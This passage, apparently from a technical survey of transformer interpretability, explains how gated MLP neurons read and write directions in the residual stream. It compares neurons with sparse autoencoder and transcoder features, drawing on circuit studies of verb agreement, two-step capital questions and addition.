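Neither read vector activates the neuron by itself. An input along w_gate opens the gate but leaves the up projection at zero, and an input along w_up leaves the gate closed. The two inputs that activate the neuron strongly are perpendicular, and the neuron writes in opposite directions for them. It doesn't respond to their average, (4, 0), so pooling the strong examples of both signs to look for a common direction would give the wrong one. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend counting each sign as a separate unit,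 which gives one unit that reads w_gate + w_up and writes v, and another that reads w_gate − w_up and writes −v.

The derivation assumes that g and u are similar in size. If g = 8 and u = 1, the gradient is w_gate + 8w_up, which in this example lies 7 degrees from w_up. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked the prediction on 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, and the average gradient at high activations pointed roughly in the predicted direction. An average can hide a lot of variation between tokens, so this result supports the two directions as a good summary of a neuron's strong activations but doesn't show that they describe each one exactly.

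The summary gets worse as activations get weaker. In the example, the input (4, 4) gives an activation 55 times as large as that from the opposite input, (−4, −4). For (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the activations are 0.73 and 0.27, a ratio of only 2.7. In general, the ratio is e^g, so near zero, opposite inputs can produce activations of the same sign and similar size.

At least one real neuron makes use of this. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and recorded each neuron's most extreme examples separately for the four combinations of gate sign and content sign. One neuron in the last layer writes towards the word "again", while both of its read vectors point away from "again". On 67.7 percent of tokens its gate value was positive and its content value negative, and the strongest of these examples usually came just before adverbs such as "meanwhile" or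 "instead". The clearest pattern was in the 17 percent of cases where both values were negative. There "again" was often the correct next word, for instance after "once". Two negative values give a weak positive activation, so the neuron slightly strengthens an existing prediction. A list of its largest positive activations would miss this, because those all come from cases where both values are positive, and *GLUScope* found no obvious pattern there. Splitting a neuron's activations by sign therefore separates the strong ones well but can still leave two roles mixed under the same sign.

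*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) proposes that training produces two nearly perpendicular read vectors because they allow "double checking". In the example above, a concept with the direction (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with both read vectors, although they are perpendicular to each other. The neuron has a strong positive response in only a quarter of the plane, whereas it would respond strongly across half the plane if both read vectors were (1, 0). Perpendicular vectors therefore let it detect the concept more precisely. One OLMo-7B neuron seems to work this way for the word "well". Both of its read vectors match a prediction of "well", and its largest activation in the sample was on "Oh", in a text that continued "Oh, well".

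A neuron can respond to several concepts even when its read direction is precisely defined. In the triangle of three concepts described earlier, a neuron that reads along (−1, 0) responds to the second and third concepts with strength ½ each. Sign-splitting removes one source of polysemanticity, the pooling of two read directions in one neuron, but superposition can still make each half polysemantic.

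### Reading write vectors through the vocabulary

The calculation that Gurnee and colleagues applied to sentence-ending neurons works for any neuron. Multiplying the neuron's write vector v by the model's output (unembedding) matrix U gives the neuron's score for each token, z = vU. A positive activation promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* compared these scores with the text that activates each neuron. The tokens a neuron promotes matched the contexts that activate it far more often than chance, as Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) note in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*. In 2022, Geva and colleagues extended this idea by describing each write vector as an update that promotes a small set of related tokens.

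Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, used the method to look for neurons tied to a single token. They scored each neuron by the largest dot product between its write vector and any token's embedding. In GPT-2 Large, the best-scoring neuron for a given token was usually in the later layers, so they searched only the last five. One neuron they found promotes "number". One attention head activates it in rankings such as "debuted at number one", and a different head activates it for identifiers such as "passport number". The neuron promotes a single token, but it does so for two senses of the word that a reader might well count as separate concepts.

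*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes two neurons whose inputs and outputs are both easy to interpret, in a circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects. One neuron in layer 14 is active after plural subjects, where it promotes "are", "were" and "have" and suppresses "is", "was" and "has". Another neuron in that layer is active after singular subjects and has the opposite effect. Some of the circuit's other neurons promote the wrong verb form. Replacing any one of them with its average activation increased the model's preference for the right form by 2.7 to 7.0 percent. So a neuron can have a clear trigger and a clear effect but still work against the task its circuit performs.

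Most write vectors don't give such tidy lists. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) proposes the kurtosis of the token scores z as a signal for the ones that do. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and a few extreme values raise it sharply. For example, if the scores of 100,000 tokens follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, moving 50 of them to a score of 20 raises the kurtosis to about 58.

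As a test, they took write vectors that earlier work had identified as each promoting one concept and compared them with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept vector had a higher kurtosis than 90 percent of the random neurons in Llama 2 7B and 95 percent in OLMo-7B. This is good evidence that vectors that promote one concept tend to have high kurtosis, but a vector with high kurtosis doesn't necessarily promote one concept. Kurtosis measures whether a few tokens stand out, regardless of whether they are related. A vector that strongly promotes 25 French words and 25 programming keywords would have the same kurtosis as one that promotes 50 French words just as strongly.

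Avrahamy and colleagues then used the signal to take mixed vectors apart. Their method, ROTATE, starts from one of a neuron's weight vectors w and looks for a rotated version v that minimises

L = −λ log(1 + Kurt(vU)) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term rewards high kurtosis, and the rest penalises moving away from the original vector. After finding such a direction, called a vocabulary channel, the method masks the tokens that stand out most in it and searches again, 50 times in all. It needs only the model's weights, not text.

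The evaluation of ROTATE covered 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama 3.1 8B and two of Gemma 2 2B, with w_gate as the read vector. A language model described each channel, then wrote some texts that fitted the description and some that didn't. The fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more in 46 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the layer. The figure was 33 to 49 percent for descriptions built from sparse autoencoder features and 17 to 25 percent for random descriptions. Removing a channel from w_gate also brought the neuron's activation close to zero on the inputs assigned to that channel. This is partly guaranteed, because each input is assigned to the channel it overlaps with most. Removing any other channel left the activation nearly unchanged, which is more informative because it suggests that different inputs activate the neuron through different parts of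 its read vector.

On the write side, by contrast, a neuron that fires writes all of v, including every channel in it. Avrahamy and colleagues showed that the channels are separable in the weights. When they removed one from a write vector and prompted the model to put the vector into words, that channel's tokens became 87 to 90 percent rarer, while removing a different channel made them slightly more common on average. But a neuron can't leave out a channel when it fires, so if its write vector mixes two concepts, it promotes both, and only other neurons can cancel the unwanted one. The figure of fifty channels per vector is a setting of the method and doesn't measure how many concepts a neuron contains.

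Their work gives some independent support for sign-splitting. They tried four ways to combine channel descriptions into a description of the whole neuron, and chose one that describes positive and negative activations separately. When a language model judged the resulting descriptions on inputs ranked 100th to 500th by activation, they beat descriptions optimised on top-activating examples in 63 to 69 percent of comparisons.

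### Why the vocabulary describes few neurons before the last layers

Vocabulary scores measure only a neuron's direct effect on the output. A neuron in layer 5 of 24 writes into a stream that 19 more layers read and modify, and its main effect may be to activate neurons in those layers.

To measure how common this is, Oh and colleagues trained three copies of a 24-layer model with 405 million parameters and classified every neuron by its effect when it fires. Only one neuron in twelve changed the next-token scores by more than a quarter of the gap between the two highest scores, and five in six of those were in the last quarter of the layers. These figures imply that about 28 percent of the neurons in the last six layers have a substantial direct effect on the output, against about 2 percent in the first eighteen. Seven neurons in ten barely moved the scores but did affect what later layers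 read. The exact shares depend on the cutoff, and a further group of neurons changed the scores slightly but fell below it.

This doesn't contradict ROTATE, whose channels predicted the activations of neurons in layer 4 of Gemma 2 much better than chance. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, so token directions are still meaningful in the early layers, and a list of tokens can usefully label what an early neuron reads. But the neuron doesn't necessarily make those tokens more likely as the next word. In early and middle layers, a vocabulary projection is better evidence about a direction's meaning than about the neuron's effect.

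### The cosine between reading and writing

A neuron's read and write vectors belong to the same space, since the layer adds its output to the stream it reads from. One can therefore compare them without reference to any vocabulary:

cos(k, v) = (k · v) / (‖k‖ ‖v‖)

(The cosine between a neuron and a learned feature, which compares two different units, is a separate measure.)

An ungated neuron with k = (1, 0) and v = (−0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of −0.6 between the two vectors. The input (5, 0) gives it an activation of 5, so it adds (−3, 4) to the stream, which becomes (2, 4). The component along k falls from 5 to 2. With v = (0.6, 0.8), it would rise to 8. A neuron therefore weakens the direction it detects when the cosine is negative and strengthens it when the cosine is positive. In both cases the neuron also adds 4 in a direction perpendicular to k, which accounts for 64 percent of the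 squared length of its output, so even a cosine as large as 0.6 leaves most of the output unexplained.

Two random directions in a stream of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so even a cosine as small as 0.1 would be very unlikely by chance.

Gerstner and Schütze computed these cosines for every neuron in 12 gated models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. A gated neuron has two read vectors, w_gate and w_up, to compare with v. Reversing both w_up and v leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged but flips the sign of cos(w_gate, v), so only cos(w_up, v) has a meaningful sign. They used cos(w_up, v) to decide whether a neuron strengthens ("enriches") or weakens ("depletes") what it reads.

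In all 12 models, the median of cos(w_up, v) was positive in the early layers and negative in the final ones. In Llama 3.2 3B, which is typical, a quarter of neurons had a cosine above 0.5 in absolute value between v and at least one read vector, rising to half in layers 7 to 11. Over 80 percent of this quarter were strengthening neurons whose gate reads something separate from what they write. Very few neurons had a cosine close to 1, so strengthening neurons do more than amplify what they read. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that they add related information, such as "Dublin" when the stream contains "Ireland", and that weakening neurons in late layers remove information that the next prediction doesn't need. Both are hypotheses that they had not yet tested by ablation.

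Treating a neuron as two units, one for each sign of its activation, complicates the analysis. Suppose w_gate and w_up are perpendicular and equally long, with cos(w_up, v) = 0.6 and cos(w_gate, v) = 0. For positive activations, the effective read direction w_gate + w_up has a cosine of 0.6/√2 = 0.42 with v. For negative activations, w_gate − w_up has the same cosine with −v, so the neuron strengthens what it detects in both cases. If the cosines of w_gate and w_up with v are swapped, the results are 0.42 and −0.42, so the neuron strengthens its input for positive activations and weakens it for negative ones. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons with both arrangements. One of the second kind, in OLMo-7B, promotes "when" if the context points to time-related words and suppresses it otherwise.

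### Testing whether training pairs the two

A layer with 4,096 neurons has 4,096 read vectors and 4,096 write vectors. Oh and colleagues asked whether it matters which read vector is paired with which write vector. They worked mainly with ungated models that they trained themselves, with 29, 124 and 405 million parameters. They defined a neuron's read direction as the gradient of its activation, adjusted for the normalisation step before the layer and averaged over a sample of text.

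Their re-pairing test keeps all the read and write directions of a trained layer and shuffles the write directions among the neurons 999 times. For each arrangement it computes the matrix J = Σ vₕuₕᵀ, where uₕ is the read direction of neuron h. J describes how a small change in the stream changes the layer's output. The test then scores how symmetric J is:

C(J) = ⟨J, Jᵀ⟩ / ‖J‖²

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of J and its transpose. If every neuron wrote exactly along its own read direction, forwards or backwards, J would equal its transpose and C would be 1. For a layer with one neuron, C is the square of the cosine between its read and write directions. Shuffling leaves the set of read directions and the set of write directions unchanged, so a difference in C must come from how they are paired.

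Every trained model scored higher than all 999 of its shuffled versions, while untrained models fell within the shuffled range, so training produces the pairing. The score also reflects connections between different neurons. In the middle layers, only about a third of ⟨J, Jᵀ⟩ came from neurons' own read-write pairs, and the rest came from neurons that read what other neurons write and vice versa.

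To find the sign of the effect, Oh and colleagues took the dot product of each neuron's averaged read direction with its write direction. In the 405-million-parameter models, it was negative for 83.2 percent of neurons, compared with about half before training. Among the 16 neurons in each layer with the largest absolute dot products, it was negative for 98.5 percent. The 83.2 percent figure counts weakly and strongly negative neurons equally, although the size of the effect varies widely among neurons. Depending on the layer, 133 to 471 of the 4,096 neurons account for half of the sum of the squared dot products.

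In another experiment, Oh and colleagues shuffled the write vectors among the neurons at one of four points in training, then resumed training on the same data. Each write vector turned towards the one paired with its new read vector in an undisturbed run, while the read vectors hardly moved. When the researchers shuffled the read vectors instead, the write vectors again adapted. This is partly because the update to a write vector weights each token by the neuron's activation, so the read vector determines which tokens shape it. For the shuffles at the three earlier points, the model's loss returned to normal even though the write vectors only reached a cosine of about one half with their counterparts. Training thus tends to fit write vectors to read vectors, but a different pairing can perform equally well.

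The negative sign also depends on structure in the training text. It appeared within the first few percent of training on web text, stories, news and books. When Oh and colleagues shuffled the tokens of the web text, the dot products of each layer's strongest neurons summed to nearly zero at the end of training.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Gerstner and Schütze found mostly strengthening in early layers and weakening at the end. Oh and colleagues found weakening nearly everywhere. Their ungated models show the opposite trend to Gerstner and Schütze's, as the share of strengthening neurons rises with depth, from almost none to between a quarter and a half in the second half of the network.

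The activation function is part of the explanation. Gerstner and Schütze used raw weights and Oh and colleagues used averaged gradients, but the choice hardly matters in the ungated models, where both methods gave the same sign for 96 to 99 percent of neurons in the two larger sizes. Earlier work on ungated models also fits the pattern Oh and colleagues found. Gerstner and Schütze point out that studies of GPT-2 and OPT found, mainly in early layers, neurons that weaken or suppress what they detect. So even with raw weights throughout, gated and ungated models differ.

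In gated models the choice of read direction matters as well. The gradient of a gated neuron's activation is

σ(g)·w_up + u·σ′(g)·w_gate

and the factor σ(g) can be negative. Suppose the gate value is −1 on 95 percent of tokens and 3 on the other 5 percent. Swish turns these into −0.27 and 2.86, which average to −0.11. The w_up part of the averaged gradient therefore points along −w_up, although the neuron's strong activations all come from tokens where it points along +w_up. If cos(w_up, v) is 0.6 and the w_gate part averages out, the raw weights class this neuron as strengthening and the averaged gradient classes it as weakening.

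OLMo-1B, a gated model that appears in both studies, behaves much like this example. Oh and colleagues report that its first layers appear to strengthen what they read from the stream when judged by raw weights, but actually oppose it, as the averaged gradients show. Their result for the whole layer is convincing, but it describes the response to a small change averaged over ordinary text, and a given neuron may be almost inactive on most of that text. The raw cosine better describes a gated neuron whose gate is open. For a neuron's strong activations, the effective directions w_gate + w_up and w_gate − w_up would be better than either measure, but neither study is based on them.

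The models also differ in size and training data, so gating and the choice of read direction may not account for the whole gap. In the gated models in *GLUScope*, neurons whose gates are open more often tend to have a lower cos(w_up, v). A 2024 study by Gurnee and colleagues likewise found that in the ungated GPT-2 and Pythia models, most neurons that fire very often write almost directly against their read direction. Nobody has yet explained why training favours this.

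### A learned pairing is not a single concept

The re-pairing and regrowth experiments strongly suggest that the directions a neuron reads and writes belong together, so it is reasonable to study them as one unit. But the cosine between them does not show how many concepts the unit represents. For example, a neuron that reads the sum of two unrelated concept directions and writes the negative of that sum has a cosine of −1, yet it is polysemantic in both what it reads and what it writes. The cosine could also be 0 for a perfectly monosemantic neuron, such as one that detects France and promotes "Paris".

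Two of the OLMo-7B neurons that Gerstner and Schütze examined show the same mismatch in a real model. One promotes "there" where the next word should be about place, for example after "here or". It is among the easiest of their neurons to describe, yet neither of its read vectors has a cosine similarity above 0.5 in absolute value with its write vector. The other, the "again" neuron, has strongly opposed read and write vectors, and most of its activations have no obvious connection with "again".

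## How neurons compare with learned features

Most researchers stopped using neurons as their unit of analysis after 2023. That year, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic) and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham and colleagues) reported that the features sparse autoencoders learned from language models looked much cleaner than neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the change largely to automatic interpretability scores. Learned features scored higher than neurons in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, and in 2025 Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose found that transcoders scored higher still. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic), also from 2025, reported that transcoders were also better than neurons as a replacement for a feed-forward layer.

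Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen and colleagues tested neurons only by keeping the most active ones, and never ran their own gradient-based tracing method on neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* scored thresholded neurons as if they were SAE features. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, it showed that these neurons can match learned features on standard benchmarks.

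### A small circuit for verb agreement

Arora and colleagues took their main task from an SAE study, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks and colleagues, 2025). Each prompt stops just before a verb, and each prompt with a singular subject is paired with one whose subject is plural. For example, "The parent" should continue with "is", and "The parents" with "are". Three harder templates add a phrase after the subject ("The secretaries near the cars") or use a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers"). For each template, they used 300 pairs to find a circuit in Llama 3.1 8B and 40 others to test it.

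The test measures the margin m, which is the model's score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit C made of neurons, they freeze every other neuron at its average activation and let the rest of the model run, which gives m(C). The full model has the margin m(M), and m(∅) is the margin with every neuron frozen. Two ratios then describe the circuit:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

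completeness = (m(not C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(not C) comes from the reverse experiment, which freezes the circuit and leaves all other neurons active. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name.

For example, suppose the margin is 4 in the full model and 0.5 with every neuron frozen. If the circuit alone gives a margin of 3.65, its faithfulness is 3.15 / 3.5 = 0.9. If the model without the circuit has a margin of 0.85, completeness is 0.35 / 3.5 = 0.1. Completeness shows whether other neurons could do the same job without the circuit. If they could, and the circuit is also enough on its own, both ratios are high.

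Earlier work compared SAE features with the coordinates of the feed-forward layer's output, probably because those SAEs reconstruct that output and their features replace its coordinates. Arora and colleagues' importance scores help explain why circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. Neurons' scores are more spread out, with more extreme values, so a few top neurons together have a large effect. The top neurons are also spread fairly evenly across the model's layers, while the top output coordinates are mostly in the last two.

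### How RelP ranks neurons

Finding the smallest circuit by trial and error is impossible with 458,752 neurons, so Arora and colleagues scored every neuron's importance and kept the k highest. They first used a standard method, integrated gradients. It moves one neuron's activation in steps from its value on the partner prompt to its value on the original, averages the gradient of the margin over those steps, and multiplies that average by the total change in activation. The resulting neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits.

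They closed the gap with a method called RelP, which works as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record each neuron's activation, v on the original and v′ on the partner.
2. For the original prompt, treat three quantities as constants when computing gradients: the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation step, and the sigmoid factor in the Swish function, which is x multiplied by sigmoid(x). The model's output stays the same, but almost everything in it is now linear.
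3. Halve the gradient wherever the model multiplies a gate value by a content value, since that product is still not linear.
4. Compute the gradient of the margin with respect to every neuron in a single backward pass, and multiply each neuron's gradient by v − v′.
5. Average the scores over the 300 pairs, keep the k highest, and test that circuit in the original model.

The third step halves the credits to prevent double counting. For example, a neuron with a gate value of 3, a content value of 2 and a sigmoid factor close to 1 has an activation of 6. The gradient with respect to the gate value is 2, so the gate gets a credit of 2 × 3 = 6. The gradient with respect to the content value is 3, so the content gets a credit of 3 × 2 = 6. The two credits add up to 12, twice the activation, and halving them brings the total back to 6.

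With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching SAE features. RelP needs one backward pass, while integrated gradients took ten. But on a benchmark that ranks attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, RelP's average error tied with that of a simpler one-pass gradient method.

Neurons matched SAEs when researchers ranked units with RelP, but were slightly behind with integrated gradients. The ranking only selects a candidate circuit, which is then tested on the unmodified model, so RelP found a small circuit that integrated gradients had missed. There may be smaller SAE circuits that both methods miss. The comparison otherwise favored the SAEs, because their circuits could include an error node containing everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Neurons also came close to SAEs in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. None of these experiments included transcoders.

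The figure of 200 covers only part of how the model chooses a verb. The attention layers ran normally. Freezing the other neurons at their averages also preserves whatever the prompts have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next, so the circuit has to supply only the difference between singular and plural. Setting the excluded neurons to zero is a harsher test, but neurons still gave the smallest circuits under it in a version of the experiment without partner prompts. The circuit may also contain fewer than 200 different neurons, because Arora and colleagues counted a neuron separately at each token position.

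A circuit can be small without its units being monosemantic. Two hundred neurons could control verb agreement while each also does something unrelated in other text, so judging whether they are monosemantic requires looking at what else they respond to.

### What the neurons in these circuits respond to

Arora and colleagues examined a 500-unit circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". At the subject and the word after it, the important neurons were mostly in the middle layers and often encoded whether a noun is singular or plural. For example, neuron 4140 in layer 17 activates positively on plural nouns in several languages, including English acronyms such as "EVs". At the last word before the verb, the important neurons were mostly in the final layers and encoded the verb's form.

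Other neurons were less clear-cut. Neuron 12056 in layer 19 activates negatively on plural subjects in English, such as "they". Its positive activations are less clean and seem to involve plural forms of the Spanish and Portuguese verbs for "to be able to". This neuron supports treating the two signs as separate units, because only its negative half could be described as a detector of plural subjects.

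A second case study used a question that takes two steps of reasoning: "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Lindsey and colleagues had traced this computation in an Anthropic model with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. They found groups of features for Dallas, for Texas and for saying the name of a capital. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the same question and kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5 percent of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. They removed 12 neurons by hand because these were active on every dataset and at many positions. From the remaining 257, they picked 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions.

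The 23 neurons fell into six groups that match the earlier ones: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers already knew the groups when they read the neurons' descriptions and kept fewer than one in ten. Some of the neurons they kept fit their groups only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the description of one "say Austin" neuron refers to words ending in "un".

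Steering was a better test because it could have failed. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations of each group by a factor between −4 and 4 and checked the model's top answer. Steering five of the six groups changed the answer in the expected way. For instance, the model named capitals of other states when the "Texas" group was suppressed. The exception was the "state" group. These results support the roles of the chosen groups, but they don't show how much of the computation runs through the other 234 neurons.

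The clearest result for a single neuron comes from neuron 8079 in layer 23, which belongs to the "say a capital" group. Its negative activations are described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Arora and colleagues scaled its activation between zero and twice the normal value on 50 questions about different cities. In most of them, scaling this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". Huang and colleagues had found no neuron in GPT-2 XL that changed an answer by itself, so this is unusually direct evidence that a neuron can control one step of a computation. But all 50 questions were about state capitals, so the experiment didn't test whether the neuron has other roles.

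Arora and colleagues used 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99 to look for neurons whose importance scores depend on the last digit of the sum. They found strong candidates for all ten digits. The best candidate, in layer 21, distinguished sums ending in 1 from the rest almost perfectly. As a check, they also searched for neurons that track the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9, which should not help with base-ten addition, and found none.

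The automatic descriptions of these neurons come from ordinary text. The description of the neuron for sums ending in 7 mentions years such as 2017 and 1797, which suggests that the neuron responds to numbers ending in 7 in both arithmetic and ordinary text. The neuron for sums ending in 1 has a description about the word "and" before lists. The experiment can't show whether this neuron has two unrelated roles or its description is wrong. The descriptions of most of the other last-digit neurons mention numbers or dates in general.

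### Which tasks favour which unit

Shabalin and Piotrowski split neurons by sign and compared them with transcoder features on a wider range of tasks. The table combines their results with the SAE comparison by Arora and colleagues.

| Task | Neurons | Learned features | Better unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small circuit for verb agreement, Llama 3.1 8B | about 200 units | similar size (SAEs) | neither |
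| Detecting a broad property with one unit, average over 113 tasks | 84 to 88% ranked correctly, depending on the model | 79 to 85% | neurons |
| A unit whose strongest activation is on a given two-word phrase, Gemma 3 4B | 0% of phrases | 75.6% | features |
| Telling two units apart by their strongest examples, Gemma 3 4B | similar score | similar score | neither |
| Telling them apart by examples from the whole activation range | lower score | higher score | features |
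| Covering the computation with 10 to 100 units per token | lower score | higher score for one family of transcoders | features |

The 113 tasks in the second row come from a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that SAE features gave no advantage over simple classifiers. The tasks include identifying a text's language and sentiment, and detecting whether it is toxic or is program code. Neurons had a higher average score than features on all eight models that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best neuron did better than the best feature on 79 tasks, worse on 15 and practically the same on 19. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the best layer for each task by its test score, which makes both neurons and features look slightly better than they are.

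The features probably score lower partly because they are narrow. A dictionary with over 100,000 features can divide a property such as toxicity among many of them, so each one misses most of the cases. If so, combining several features should recover some of the loss. Using sixteen units instead of one did reduce the neurons' lead in Llama 3.1 8B from 4.0 to 1.4 percentage points.

### Two-word phrases

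Narrow units are an advantage when the target is narrow. Shabalin and Piotrowski noticed that features beat neurons mostly on tasks about pairs of words, and extended the test to the 1,500 phrases described earlier, such as "social security". In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, the best single feature ranked examples correctly 96 to 99 percent of the time, compared with 85 to 89 percent for the best neuron.

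In ordinary web text, the chosen feature activated most strongly on the phrase itself for 75.6 percent of phrases, while no neuron passed this check. Yet Shabalin and Piotrowski report in their main text an average probing score of 0.988 for the neurons, where 1 would be perfect, but their layer-by-layer results come near that score only for probes that combine eight neurons.

A group of neurons can identify a phrase even if none of them responds only to it. Suppose three neurons all fire on "social security", and each also fires independently on 2 percent of other tokens. All three then fire together on only 0.02³ of the other tokens, or 8 in a million. A probe that reads all three would find the phrase reliably, although someone reading the top examples of any one neuron might never see it. Superposition predicts this pattern for concepts that are individually rare.

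The 75.6 percent figure comes from Gemma Scope, a set of transcoders that Google DeepMind trained for the Gemma models. In Qwen 3 4B, neurons matched 0.6 percent of phrases and an ordinary transcoder matched only 2.6 percent. A "Matryoshka" transcoder, trained so that the first part of its dictionary also works without the rest, matched 21.7 percent. The two Qwen transcoders had similar probing scores. Whether a dictionary contains dedicated features for such phrases therefore depends heavily on how researchers train it. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents the phrases as units.

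The neurons of a mixture-of-experts model did much better than those of the dense models. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, the chosen neurons in the routed experts matched 20.1 percent of phrases. The model's other neurons, apparently those of an expert that runs on every token, matched 0.9 percent. Each layer has 128 routed experts of 704 neurons each, a total of 90,112, compared with 10,240 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B. More neurons leave more room for rare concepts, but the router may also help by keeping each neuron inactive on most tokens. The experiment included only one model of this kind, so it can't separate the two explanations.

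### Weak activations and the word "red"

Neurons compare much better with learned features at the top of their activation range than they do overall. In the sort evaluation that Shabalin and Piotrowski ran on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, neurons matched transcoder features on their strongest examples but fell behind on examples from the full range. A neuron can thus be as easy to recognise as a learned feature when it is most active, but its weaker activations mix in other things.

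To find out what those other things are, they sorted up to 4,096 strong activations of each of 50 neurons into 16 clusters, according to which other neurons were active at the same time. A judge who saw ten excerpts from each of two clusters assigned a new excerpt to the correct cluster 93 percent of the time. When the judge instead saw the top examples of the four other neurons most closely tied to each cluster, accuracy was 76 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The clusters therefore differ in meaning, and the other active neurons partly indicate which meaning applies. This alone doesn't prove that the neurons are polysemantic, because a neuron for colours in general would also split into recognisable clusters for red, blue and green.

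One example shows the mixture in detail. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word "красное", and the model correctly predicted "red". No neuron in layer 22 is dedicated to red. On the Russian word, three neurons were active that respond to red among other things:

| Neuron | Activation | What its strongest examples contain |
|---|---|---|
| 7405 | 8.0 | colour words and the word "color" |
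| 5039 | 5.3 | "red", "transparent" and words about visibility |
| 10102 | 1.4 | "red", "ted" and "teddy" |

Each of the three neurons is ambiguous, but all three share the meaning "red", which can outweigh their other meanings when the layer sums their outputs. Ablation suggested that the first two neurons together write a direction that helps the model predict "red".

In a transcoder that keeps 64 features per token, Shabalin and Piotrowski found features whose top examples contained only the word "red". The write direction d of one of them is close to a combination of four neurons' write vectors:

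d ≈ 0.68 v₅₀₃₉ + 0.38 v₇₄₀₅ + 0.15 v₁₀₁₀₀ + 0.09 v₄₁₃₇

Neuron 10100 responds to "rid", "rig" and "rip", and neuron 4137 responds to the letter R. The combination has a cosine of 0.85 with the feature's direction, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. Since 0.85² is 0.72, about 28 percent of the feature's squared length is perpendicular to the combination.

The feature represents a combination that the model does produce, as learned features are supposed to do. But on this prompt, the Gemma Scope transcoder for the same layer had no such feature, only near-copies of the three ambiguous neurons, including one that mixes "red" with "transparent". Such copies are common in transcoders, so comparing features with neurons often partly means comparing neurons with copies of themselves. The example, which Shabalin and Piotrowski call preliminary, shows that a transcoder can resolve a polysemantic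 neuron but doesn't show how often this happens.

### Do SAE features separate concepts better?

The separability study by Fereidouni and colleagues found a much clearer advantage for SAEs. On its scale from 0 (identical activations for every concept) to 1 (completely separate), the average unit of the original Gemma 2 2B scored 0.37 on news topics. The average SAE feature scored 0.65 in a dictionary with 16,000 features and 0.71 in one with 65,000. SAEs also scored higher on the other four datasets, which covered parts of speech, named entities, emotions and encyclopedia categories.

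The "neurons" in this study are coordinates of a layer's hidden state, not activations inside the feed-forward layer. Arbitrary coordinates of this kind made circuits 100 times larger in the experiments by Arora and colleagues. The study shows that SAE features are better than those coordinates, but it has little bearing on feed-forward neurons.

The score is also biased toward units that rarely fire. A unit scores a perfect 1 if all its activations fall within one concept, so a feature that fired on a single text would score 1 whatever it responded to. With four equally common topics, a feature that fired on three random texts would have a one in sixteen chance of scoring 1. A wide, sparse dictionary probably contains many rarely active features, which could explain some of the gap.

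A second experiment avoids this problem by changing the model's activations. Fereidouni and colleagues tried to remove one concept while leaving the others intact. Their method weakens each activation according to how probable it is that the target concept produced it. They subtracted the model's average loss of accuracy on the other concepts from its loss on the target concept. On news topics, the difference was 0.60 with the larger SAE and 0.35 with the original coordinates, and text prediction worsened less with the SAE. Across all datasets and SAEs, the method worked better on SAE features in 38 of 40 comparisons.

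When the relevant units were set to zero outright, SAE features were better in only 19 of 40 comparisons. So even SAE features often carry more than the target concept, and telling the concepts apart requires using the strength of the activation. To test neurons, the same experiment would have to use feed-forward activations, split by sign.

### Tracing whole computations

Learned features also have an advantage when a researcher wants an explanation short enough to read. An attribution graph shows which units influenced which others between the prompt and the model's prediction, with error nodes for whatever the chosen units fail to capture. The replacement score measures how much of the influence passes through the units rather than the error nodes.

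Shabalin and Piotrowski computed this score on 30 prompts. With 10 to 100 active units per token, which is about as many as people can use, Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons, but transcoders that keep a fixed number of features did not. A graph that includes every neuron has nothing missing and scores 1, so the disadvantage of neurons is that it takes more of them to cover the same computation. A combination like the one for "red" takes several neurons but may take only one feature. The score depends on how well the units rebuild each layer's output. With a small trained correction, the most active neurons reproduce the model's predictions better than transcoders do, even though they rebuild the layers' outputs less well.

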